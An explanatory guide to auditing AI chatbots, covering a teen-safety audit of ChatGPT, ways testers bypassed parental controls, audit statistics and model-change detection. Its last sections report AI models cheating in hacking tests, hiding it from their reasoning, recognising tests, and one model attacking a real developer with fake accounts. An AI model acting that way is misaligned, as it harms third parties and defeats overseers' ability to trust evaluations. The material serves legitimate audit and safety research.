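Auditors learn little about the rest of a reply by counting hotlines. Clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a teenager with an eating disorder hide her behaviour from her mother, and correctly treated her physical symptoms as dangerous. Replies were about half as long as before, but on matched prompts their reading level had risen from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a serious prompt included a question, usually to check whether the teenager was safe, but only 13% did afterwards.

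ChatGPT refused all the romantic and sexual roleplay that testers explicitly asked for, before and after the launch. It was less consistent about violence. In one case it declined to act out a scene in which someone threatens herself with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence.

Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk", the worst of its five levels. The rating combines how severe a harm is with how likely it is, and any severe harm more likely than "unlikely" gets the worst level. Since ChatGPT missed the 95% mark in both windows, the July version would probably have received the same rating. Common Sense Media uses the rating to judge whether teenagers should use the product, and here it judged that they shouldn't. The separate measures are a better guide to whether the new mode helped.

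OpenAI replied that its aggregate data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the period, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*. Both claims could be true, because the auditors measured how ChatGPT answered a fixed set of prompts, while OpenAI's total also depends on how many teenagers used the product and what they talked about. For instance, a rise in conversations about drugs would increase the total even if replies about depression had got worse.

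### The dispute over parental alerts

A parent who links their account to a teenager's can receive an alert if a conversation suggests serious danger. To find out what triggers an alert, the auditors created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account before starting to chat. They played four fictional teenagers, each with a backstory, some opening messages and instructions for how the conversation should deepen. One was suicidal, one was self-harming and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and although all of them included explicit disclosures, no parent account received an alert.

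Four alerts arrived during the main tests, which ran for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and one three days after it. The two after the launch each came within an hour of testing on the topic. The auditors concluded that alerts seem to depend on how much worrying history an account has built up, not on how serious a single conversation is.

When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it told the auditors that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, it also suggested that a technical issue might have delayed messages. OpenAI publicly called the findings inaccurate, saying most of the testing might have come too early.

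IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that the auditors rechecked their accounts, found that some but not all fell inside the three-hour window, and stood by their findings. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, they also said that OpenAI had confirmed before the tests that the teen features were fully launched.

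OpenAI's objection is much too broad. A three-hour delay could explain missing alerts on new accounts, but it can't explain weeks of replies without a hotline, or missing alerts on accounts that had been linked for longer. The strength of this last evidence depends on the number of those accounts, which the auditors give only as "some". If there were six, and none produced an alert, the true chance of an alert in such a conversation would be below about 39%, with 95% confidence, which is far too low for a safety feature. If there were only two, the chance could be as high as 78%.

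The auditors' theory that account history affects alerts is also open to doubt. The accounts that produced alerts had older links as well as longer histories, so either could be the reason. One alert came from a test on 28 August, only three days after the second window opened, so that account may have had days of history rather than the weeks the auditors describe. The alert about disordered eating came from a test on 11 September. OpenAI had announced such alerts on 18 August but, according to the auditors, didn't switch them on until 10 September, so any earlier test for them was bound to fail.

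Human reviewers are another possible cause. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that trained reviewers evaluate serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before an alert goes out. Engadget reports that OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour. A test persona therefore has to trigger the automated filter and also convince a reviewer, who may decide not to alert anyone if they suspect a test.

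The test exposed a problem even if OpenAI is right about the delay. A parent who links the accounts one night because they are worried may get no alert that night. The help page now warns that alerts may not work for "up to a few hours" after linking, but OpenAI added this warning only after reviewing the audit.

In November the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online harm, reported a similar result. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which gets the organisation's name slightly wrong, ChatGPT almost never notified parents when a simulated child appeared to be in crisis. This supports the auditors' result if the parent and child accounts had been linked long enough.

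### Checking that a feature is active

Auditors can avoid most of this argument by proving that a feature works at all before testing when it fails. To test alerts, they need at least one account that has already produced one. If the same conversation no longer triggers an alert on that account, the feature may be broken or switched off, and a lack of alerts on the other accounts means little. Auditors should also ask the company in writing how long each feature takes to activate on the type of account they are using, because "fully launched" may mean only that the company has released it.

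The auditors could test both explanations by running the same persona on 30 linked accounts: ten linked for an hour, ten linked for a week but never used, and ten linked for a week that already contain conversations about self-harm. If alerts arrive for both groups linked for a week but not for the newly linked accounts, OpenAI's explanation is probably right. If alerts arrive only for the accounts with earlier conversations, the auditors' theory is probably right.

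The auditors should record when they linked each account, when the persona first disclosed something serious, and when any alert arrived. They should then watch the parents' inboxes for at least a week, since one of the alerts before the launch took three days to arrive.

### Testing features as well as answers

Because the auditors used the app itself, they could also examine several features around the model.

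| Feature | What the testers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Age detection | Used adult accounts for seven days as young teenagers would, and said they were 13 | ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but no account moved to the teen mode |
| Memory | Described signs of psychosis, then called it a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it | ChatGPT removed the details from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult |
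| Break reminders | Sent nearly 2,000 prompts, some in three-hour sessions | Two reminders appeared, both in single chats of over 150 messages |
| Study Hours, set by a parent | Deleted a short tag that the app adds to each message | ChatGPT completed every assignment |
| Quiet Hours, set by a parent | Changed the time zone on the device | The block no longer applied |
| Pop-ups | Continued long conversations about a crisis | The app asked one persona to rate it and another to choose between two replies |

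Testers needed long sessions to understand the break reminders. No reminder appeared in three-hour sessions split across several chats, so the feature seems to track the length of one chat rather than the time a teenager spends in the app. A tester who sent each prompt in a new chat would have seen no reminders and might have concluded that the feature didn't exist.

Checking that a feature appears does not show that it works. When testers asked for finished homework with Study Mode off, ChatGPT suggested the mode in 91% of the 80 runs but completed the assignment in all of them, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. OpenAI describes Study Hours as deliberately flexible, and told the auditors that it wanted to add a little friction while leaving teenagers a choice. That is a reasonable defence, but parents who set Study Hours may expect them to be enforced.

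The age test is also hard to interpret. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, talking about puberty, middle school and summer camps. According to The News International, OpenAI replied that it needs more than the user's own statement to determine an age, and applies some protections in the meantime. But OpenAI's launch announcement promised the teen mode to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17. OpenAI may have meant an age given at registration, but parents could easily think this included an age stated in a chat. The system also uses the account's age and patterns of use, and a week of heavy testing on a new account may not resemble a real child's behaviour. The test shows that a 13-year-old could spend a week in the adult product, but it doesn't measure how often OpenAI fails to identify real children.

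An audit can also test a chatbot's reporting form. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers opened an account in September 2025, posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They drew harmful replies from ChatGPT, reported the 20 worst through OpenAI's European form and monitored the girl's inbox for two weeks. They received one answer, which didn't identify the report it concerned. The researchers had switched off the setting that lets OpenAI train on conversations, so that their test wouldn't add harmful text to the training data. Other testers could usefully do the same, as long as they record it as a change from the default.

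### Limits of the before-and-after comparison

The auditors acknowledge that the underlying model may have changed between July and late September. If it did, their comparison can't separate the effect of the new model from that of the teen mode. Testing adult accounts in both periods could have helped, because a similar ten-point fall in hotline referrals there would have made the model the likelier cause. The auditors could also have used the gradual rollout, when some teen accounts had the new mode and others didn't. Running the same prompts on both groups on the same day would have removed most of the effect of time.

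The auditors also didn't calculate how often their raters agreed. This matters little for the hotline counts, because a reply either names a hotline or doesn't, but it matters more for judgements such as "clinically sound" and for the choice of the 201 prompts, since choosing different ones would change every percentage. At least three experts reviewed the replies to each prompt, so the auditors may already have had the scores to check agreement on quality.

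All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the auditors didn't test voice, image generation or group chats. These limits are separate from the question of whether the differences between the windows are larger than chance would produce.

Common Sense Media, which takes money from the OpenAI Foundation, also has a stake in the subject because it sponsored California's Adam's Law, which OpenAI endorsed. The Los Angeles Times reports that the audit connects its findings to three of the law's requirements, on crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks. These requirements aren't in force yet, so the failures the audit found don't breach the law.

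### Ten chatbots and the same four questions

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN used a much shorter test to compare ten products in November and December 2025. They posed as two 13-year-old boys, "Daniel" in the US and "Liam" in Europe, according to Antena 3's *Investigație CNN* and Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The 18 scenarios, nine set in the US and nine in Ireland, included school attacks, assassinations and bombings.

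Each conversation had four questions. The first suggested a troubled state of mind, the second asked about past violence, and the last two asked for information about a target and a weapon. The researchers ran every conversation twice. The last two questions produced 72 replies from each chatbot and 720 in all, which matches the total in Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*.

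Many of the final questions, such as where to buy a knife, would be harmless on their own, so the test measures whether a chatbot connects a question with what the user said earlier. In one conversation, Claude refused to recommend knife shops, citing concerns about the boy's earlier questions.

The chatbots gave practical help in about three-quarters of the replies and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude refused in 49 of its 72 cases. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Snapchat's My AI also refused more often than not. Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT helped in more than half of its cases. If that description is right, the difference may come from Snapchat's instructions or filters, or from a different version of the model.

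The gap between the highest and lowest scores is wide enough to be convincing, but 36 questions asked twice are too few to rank products with similar scores. "Practical help" also included public information, such as a campus map or an office address, so the overall figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the replies would have helped much in carrying out an attack, though a chatbot that supplies a map after a boy has hinted at a school shooting has clearly failed.

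The companies mostly objected that the results were out of date, as OpenAI later did about the GAO's tests. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced newer models. Character.AI pointed to the disclaimers around its product, which is a weak answer because its chatbot had actively encouraged violence in seven cases, and telling a 13-year-old that a character is fictional doesn't stop the chatbot from doing so.

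### Combining accounts with the programming interface

Testing through user accounts is slow, and few teams can repeat a two-hour conversation hundreds of times. In an earlier study, from August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate used both accounts and the programming interface. CommBox's *Fake friend* describes how researchers held conversations of up to two hours through the accounts of three invented 13-year-olds, following a list of 20 prompts. They also sent prompts on the same themes through the interface many times, and judged 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) harmful.

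That percentage may not apply to a teenager's account, so a team that uses both methods should also send a random sample of the interface prompts through real accounts. If 53% of replies through the interface are harmful but only 30% of replies through the accounts are, the team should give parents the 30% figure.

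## Telling a real change from noise between two audits

After ChatGPT's teen mode launched, Common Sense Media found a crisis hotline in 23% of replies to serious prompts, down from 33%. The two percentages would probably have differed a little even if OpenAI had changed nothing. Before reporting a change, an auditor needs to know how large a difference an unchanged product can produce.

### Where the noise comes from

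Two audits of the same product can give different results because the model's answers vary randomly, the auditors chose different prompts, the judge made mistakes, or the product really changed.

Random variation is larger than many testers assume. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at several levels of randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one verdict (refused, partly answered or fully answered). Even with the randomness set to zero, 5% to 12% did. Many of these changes cancel out across hundreds of prompts, but they can noticeably shift a result based on 20 or 30.

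Some of the flips came from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave the same reply word for word all five times, yet the judge gave mixed verdicts on nine of them. With Llama 3.1, this happened for only one request in 643. An auditor who has measured a judge's consistency on one model can't assume the judge will be equally consistent on another.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions. Asking each question more times reduces only the first kind, and reducing the second requires more questions. Asking both versions of the model the same questions also helps, because hard questions then affect both audits.

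### Auditing an unchanged product twice

The simplest way to measure noise is to run the whole audit twice before anything changes. Kaplan calls this a null test and ran it on 40 versions and configurations of two open models. The audit used 180 prompts to test whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task needed. The two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference looked statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, as chance should produce at the usual 5% level.

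Suppose the homework tutor's judge flags 5% of the 600 replies in the weekly run. If nothing has changed, random variation will usually move the rate by no more than about 2.5 percentage points between two runs. A rise to 9% is therefore large enough to justify alerting an engineer, but a rise to 7% is not.

The company should repeat the null test on different days, because the provider's servers can add noise. Kaplan readings for the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between rented servers. The judge added much less noise. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the main comparisons. More questions would therefore have improved precision much more than a better judge.

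A null test doesn't reveal a judge's consistent errors, since they affect both runs equally. Kaplan argues that such errors cancel when the same judge scores a model before and after a change. They do cancel when nothing has changed, but they may make a real change look too small, as in the earlier example of the tutor's repair. The errors may also differ between versions if the replies change in style, as ChatGPT's did when they became half as long.

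### The arithmetic of the teen audit

Common Sense Media published no null test, but a standard formula gives a rough idea of the noise. If the two sets of replies were independent samples of *n* each, the size of a difference relative to chance would be:

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two percentages, written as decimals, and *p̄* is their average. For the hotlines, the numerator is 0.10. With 201 prompts each time, the denominator is about 0.045, so z is about 2.2. An unchanged product would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.03. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

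| Share of replies to the 201 serious prompts | Before | After | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% | 2.7 | 0.008 |
| Encouraged involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| Mentioned a general medical resource | 46% | 37% | 1.8 | 0.07 |
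| Gave any resource | 77% | 74% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

On this calculation, the share of replies with a hotline probably did fall, but the size of the fall is very uncertain, with a 95% range of about 1 to 19 percentage points. For replies with any resource, the range is from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 11, so the audit is weak evidence that this share changed at all.

Results for single topics need more care, because each rests on few prompts. On suicide and self-harm, the published percentage for hotlines fell from 88% to 77%, which fits a drop from 23 to 20 replies out of 26 and could easily be chance. The percentages for depression fit a drop from 19 replies to one out of 30, which is far too large to be chance.

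The formula assumes that the replies are independent. The auditors ran at least some of their prompts as sequences within a conversation, where one reply can influence the next. If this doubled the variance, z for the hotlines would drop to about 1.6, and the result would no longer be significant.

### Why identical prompts call for a paired test

The calculation above counts differences in difficulty between prompts as noise, even though the auditors sent the same prompts both times. A paired test instead compares each prompt's result in the first audit with its result in the second.

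The usual paired test for yes-or-no results is McNemar's. It sets aside every prompt with the same result both times, since these give no information about a change. If *b* prompts lost a hotline and *c* prompts gained one, the test statistic is:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

When two audits use the same test cases, McNemar's test compares the number of cases the model failed in the first audit but passed in the second (*b*) with the number it passed in the first but failed in the second (*c*). If nothing has changed, these gains and losses should be about equal. The test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When *b* and *c* add up to fewer than about 25, an exact version of the test is safer.

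Common Sense Media published the totals but not *b* and *c*. About 66 replies named a hotline before the launch and 46 after, so *b* must exceed *c* by 20. The percentages for substance use imply that at least 13 prompts gained a hotline. Many pairs of numbers fit these facts:

| Prompts that lost a hotline | Prompts that gained one | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 13 | 8.7 | 0.003 |
| 51 | 31 | 4.9 | 0.03 |
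| 66 | 46 | 3.6 | 0.06 |

The middle row shows the figures for independent samples. The true figures are probably closer to the top row, because a prompt that obviously needs a hotline is likely to get one in both audits. The auditors could settle this by publishing two numbers for each measure. For replies with any resource, even a paired test would probably find no significant change. A fall of six replies is significant only if almost no prompts moved the other way, and the rise in the share of eating-disorder replies with a resource suggests that some did.

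An auditor has to keep the result for every prompt, with an identifier that links it to the same prompt in the next audit. Missing replies can also bias the comparison. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) compared how often models produced malicious code, but only 637 of its 1,377 prompts were completed by every model. A paired comparison of those 637 leaves out the rest, which may well have been the more dangerous ones.

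### False alarms from many measures

An auditor who tests 20 independent measures on an unchanged product has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level. The teen audit reported several measures for each of 13 mental health conditions, so a few false alarms would be unsurprising.

Holm's correction reduces this risk. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of whether models refuse more often when told they are being tested, applied the correction to sets of 24 tests.

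Two of seven measures pass after the correction is applied to the six in the table above and to the share of replies that contained a question. That share fell from nearly all to 13% and passes easily. Urgent language passes so narrowly that rounding in the published percentages could change the outcome. The other five, including hotlines, fail, though some of them might pass with paired tests.

A stricter threshold also makes real changes easier to miss, which is a serious drawback in a safety audit. Choosing one or two main measures in advance and treating the rest as leads to follow up is usually better. For the teen audit, the share of replies that included any resource would have been a natural choice, because the pass mark already applied to crisis referrals.

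### How many cases an audit needs

A small audit can miss a large change. For two independent samples, the number of cases needed in each audit is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, so the audit would detect a real change of that size four times out of five. If the tutor's failure rate rises from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 cases per audit.

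| Rise in the failure rate | Cases needed in each audit |
|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | about 140 |
| 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| 5% to 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% to 6% | about 8,100 |

By the same arithmetic, an audit with 201 prompts could reliably detect a fall in hotlines only if the fall was about 12 or 13 points or more. The audit was therefore a little too small to reliably detect a fall of ten points, the size it found.

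Pairing can reduce the number of cases needed. If 6% of cases start to fail and 1% stop failing, the failure rate still rises by five points, but about 220 cases are enough to detect this. The auditor can estimate these percentages from a pilot, as *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) did to plan a larger study.

Rewordings of one question don't count as independent cases. Kaplan found that similarity among the answers to a question's six wordings increased the variance of some comparisons up to threefold.

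When an audit finds no significant change, the report should state how large a change the audit could have missed, just as the 3/*n* bound shows how high the success rate could be when no attack in a run succeeds. One of Kaplan's comparisons ruled out shifts of more than 3 points, while another ruled out only shifts of more than 8.6 points, and a report that described both as "no change" would omit that difference.

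### What mixed models add

The tutor's weekly run has 600 replies but only 60 requests. Whether that is a large sample depends on what the company wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) starts from the distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

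Suppose the tutor writes the essay 20% of the time on average, but its rate varies between assignments with a standard deviation of 20 points. The margins of error at 95% confidence would be:

| Design | For these requests | For all similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 requests, 10 tries each | ±2.8 points | ±5.8 points |
| 60 requests, 20 tries each | ±2.0 points | ±5.4 points |
| 120 requests, 5 tries each | ±2.8 points | ±4.5 points |

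Doubling the number of tries on the same requests hardly helps the company learn about assignments it hasn't tested. Spreading the original 600 tries over twice as many requests helps more and costs no more to run.

A mixed model estimates each question's difficulty and each system's performance together. It treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, so results from all the systems help show which questions are hard. Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 frontier models and three capability benchmarks. The scores were similar to those from simpler methods, but the margins of error for generalized accuracy were often narrower.

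The model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which the systems averaged about 83%. On problems about tables, the systems were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than others. On problems about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on any one question, but their performance varied less between questions. In a safety audit, the first pattern would point to particular prompts that need fixing, and the second to a safeguard that works unreliably everywhere.

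Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how military testers use the same technique to account for daily variation in a system's performance. The tutor's company could run its requests on several days before and after an update, so that one day of server trouble wouldn't look like a lasting change.

Mixed models need more assumptions than a simple average, for instance about how difficulty is distributed among questions. A company without a statistician can use a cruder method called the bootstrap. The company draws 60 requests at random from its 60, allowing repeats, recalculates the change between audits, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a reasonable margin of error. Each request must be drawn with all its tries, because drawing single replies would make the margin too narrow.

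### Creating drift of a known strength

An audit that correctly reports no change when nothing has changed might still miss a real change. To check for this, Kaplan trained models on partly harmful medical advice. Every version of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on the same 6,000 questions, and only the share of harmful answers differed. Kaplan compared them with a version trained entirely on correct answers, so that any effect of the extra training itself would cancel out.

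With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of acceptable answers about self-interest fell by about 5 percentage points when a quarter of the training answers were harmful. It fell by 15 points when half were harmful, 30 when three-quarters were, and 43 when all were. The audit could detect changes of roughly 6.5 to 8 points in this setting, so it missed the 5-point drop and detected the other three.

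A single overall score would have hidden the problem, because averaging over seven kinds of behaviour dilutes a change in one of them. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, the fully harmful version's overall score fell by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, even though self-interest had worsened by about 18 points.

The largest of several noisy figures is usually too large, so Kaplan wrote new questions about self-interest, the worst of the seven results, and tested again. The fall was 12 points instead of 18. The most dramatic results in the teen audit may also look less dramatic on new prompts.

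This method is the most careful of those described here, but the evidence for it comes from two small open models and from drift that the experimenter caused, so it doesn't show how often providers' own updates cause drift of this size.

### Score changes between releases

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined changes that developers made themselves. It tested three successive generations of four open chat model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each model answered 200 fixed questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, fairness and safety, in three prompt formats.

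Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 points from one model generation to the next, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation where nothing had changed. The average stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points with any one benchmark or model family left out. Newer models scored lower in 47.5% of the comparisons. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then dropped to 24.7%.

Some of this change may come from the test rather than the models. The researchers cut off each reply at 64 tokens. In one of the three formats, they asked the model to reason first and counted the last answer letter in its reply. A newer model that reasoned at greater length might have been cut off before answering, and so scored worse without being less truthful. The researchers also used altered versions of four of the five benchmarks.

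The researchers had stored only totals, so they couldn't run a paired test even though every model had answered the same questions. They therefore treat 2.2 points as a rough guide, and have since changed their software to save each answer.

The gaps between releases ranged from less than a month to about nine months, and the study does not support a universal rule such as a retest every six months. Fan and colleagues recommend a retest after each materially new release, including a change to the weights, the training recipe or the template that formats a conversation. The models all had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so the changes may differ in size in the largest commercial products. The recommendation is sensible for those products too, because only a retest can show how much their behaviour has changed.

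### Checking whether an interface still serves the same model

A customer can follow that recommendation only if it knows about the release. When a provider changes a model without announcing it, the customer has to detect the change from the outside.

One way to tell a real change from noise is to save a batch of replies and compare it with a later batch. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measure how much replies to the same prompt differ within each batch and between the two. They then shuffle the replies between batches many times to see how often chance would produce a gap that large. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test typically caught 77% of alterations, such as storing the weights less precisely or adding a hidden watermark to the text. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models differed from the version Meta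 had released, and each check cost less than a dollar.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheaper method. With randomness set to zero, a model nearly always starts its reply to a given input with the same token. For a few inputs, two tokens are so closely tied that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie. The method works like this:

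1. Send many very short inputs, three times each, and keep five whose first token varies.
2. Send each of these 50 times to record the normal mixture.
3. Later, send each one three times and compare the answers with that mixture.

If the two tokens are equally likely, three answers to the same input will match by chance a quarter of the time. This will happen on all five inputs in only about one check in 1,000, so matching answers on every input are strong evidence of a change.

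The researchers monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents a year for each service. The method needs suitable inputs, which they found on only 78% of the 131 services in a wider survey. It also needs control over the randomness setting, which an ordinary chatbot account doesn't offer. Auditors who use such accounts can still compare batches of replies, preferably from fresh accounts with no saved memories.

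A dishonest provider could try to evade these checks by swapping the model for only some requests, or by sending suspicious ones to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like normal traffic and compares the replies with those from the auditor's own copy of the model. As *DiFR* (2025) points out, this requires the copy's word probabilities, so it suits open models. For a closed model, the customer's own earlier replies are usually the only reference. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to agents, using how often a model chooses each of its tools.

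None of these checks identifies the cause of a change. The provider may have trained the model further, compressed it to save money, edited its hidden instructions, or replaced it. Server faults can also change a model's output. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. They found eight changes themselves. A public changelog directly confirmed one of these, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with twice as many parameters.

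The checks don't show whether a change matters either. The cheaper method can often detect a single step of extra training, which users might not notice. The tutor's company could run it every hour and treat an alarm as a reason to repeat the behaviour audit that day. If the audit finds more essays, the company can give the provider the time of the alarm and ask what changed. If essays increase with no alarm, the company should first examine its own hidden instructions, filters and documents, because the check tests only the provider's model.

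## When results mislead: cheating, recognised tests and the wrong version

Even a test with enough cases and a well-checked judge can give misleading results. The model may have taken a shortcut, reacted to signs that it was being tested, or been trained on the questions. The tester may also have examined a different version from the one deployed.

### Cheating

If the furniture shop scores its assistant on the number of complaints closed, an assistant that closes them without answering will score very well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this kind of behaviour in its own tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. An action can count as cheating even if the model didn't mean to deceive anyone.

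In these tests, a model has to find a string hidden in a simulated computer system and may hack only within set limits. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Common methods included searching the web for solutions and attacking systems other than the target. If every model had 475 independent runs, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be chance, but the rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are too close to rank the two models. More capable models did not cheat more often, and the Institute thinks training methods, not just ability, substantially shape this behaviour.

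The Institute calls these rates lower bounds because the monitor that read the runs was a language model and may have missed some attempts. If it missed a fifth of the attempts and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 17.6%. False alarms would lower that estimate, and the Institute revised the monitor several times to reduce them.

Asking the models about cheating could not replace a monitor, because they didn't consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7, which decides at each step how much reasoning to write, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40%.

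The clearest warning sign of cheating is a success without the steps that should lead to it. UK AISI has people read transcripts for every capability result it publishes, which takes time that a tester with a release deadline may not have. A tester who finds cheating should show how much it affects the score. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, 12 of them by a shortcut. Counting those 12 as failures gives 48%, while leaving them out gives 55% (48 of 88). The agent might have solved some of them without the shortcut, so the report should include both figures.

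A faulty task can lead a model to cheat too. The Institute once mistakenly set an impossible task, and the model set off a security alert by trying to reach the Institute's own test infrastructure from an outside service. Testers should solve each task themselves before giving it to an agent. They can also include a few deliberately impossible tasks in a well-isolated environment, since any "success" on those must come from cheating or a scoring error.

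### When a model recognises the test

Test environments often look artificial. A simulated company may have no old emails, and an invented pupil may never make a spelling mistake. An agent can use such details to recognise a test. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment in which an agent in an isolated environment identified the Institute by name and worked out who was operating it.

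When a model recognises a test, the result can be biased in either direction. If the model treats the test as a check on its conduct, it may behave better than it would with real users, which makes the audit too reassuring. But it may do things it would otherwise avoid if it treats everyone involved as fictional.

Researchers can count how often a model's reasoning mentions a test, but this misses cases where the model recognises a test without writing that down. Suppose the homework tutor writes the essay in 20% of conversations it treats as real and in 4% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the test conversations, the audit will find a rate of 12%. If it mentions its suspicion in only half of the conversations it recognises as tests, excluding the ones with a mention raises the rate to about 15%, which is still too low.

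A stronger method is to run the same case with and without signs of a test and compare the results. This shows whether the signs affect the model's behaviour, but not whether the "realistic" version was realistic enough. Anthropic cautions that simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones.

The main countermeasure is to make tests more like real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They produced test runs that the models couldn't reliably tell from real use, and found no confirmed sabotage. That result is more convincing than one from an obviously staged test, although two of the models often refused to help with the safety research.

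### The attack on a real software project

During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. The Institute had asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the Institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

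Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out why. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary of it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real. They either let the model continue from there or asked it direct questions. A separate program simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

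After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit ban therefore worked much better than evidence that implied one. Testers should write the limits into the task, but a 12% failure rate is far too high to rely on instructions alone.

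The experiment also shows how badly an audit can go wrong if it only asks an agent what it would do. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

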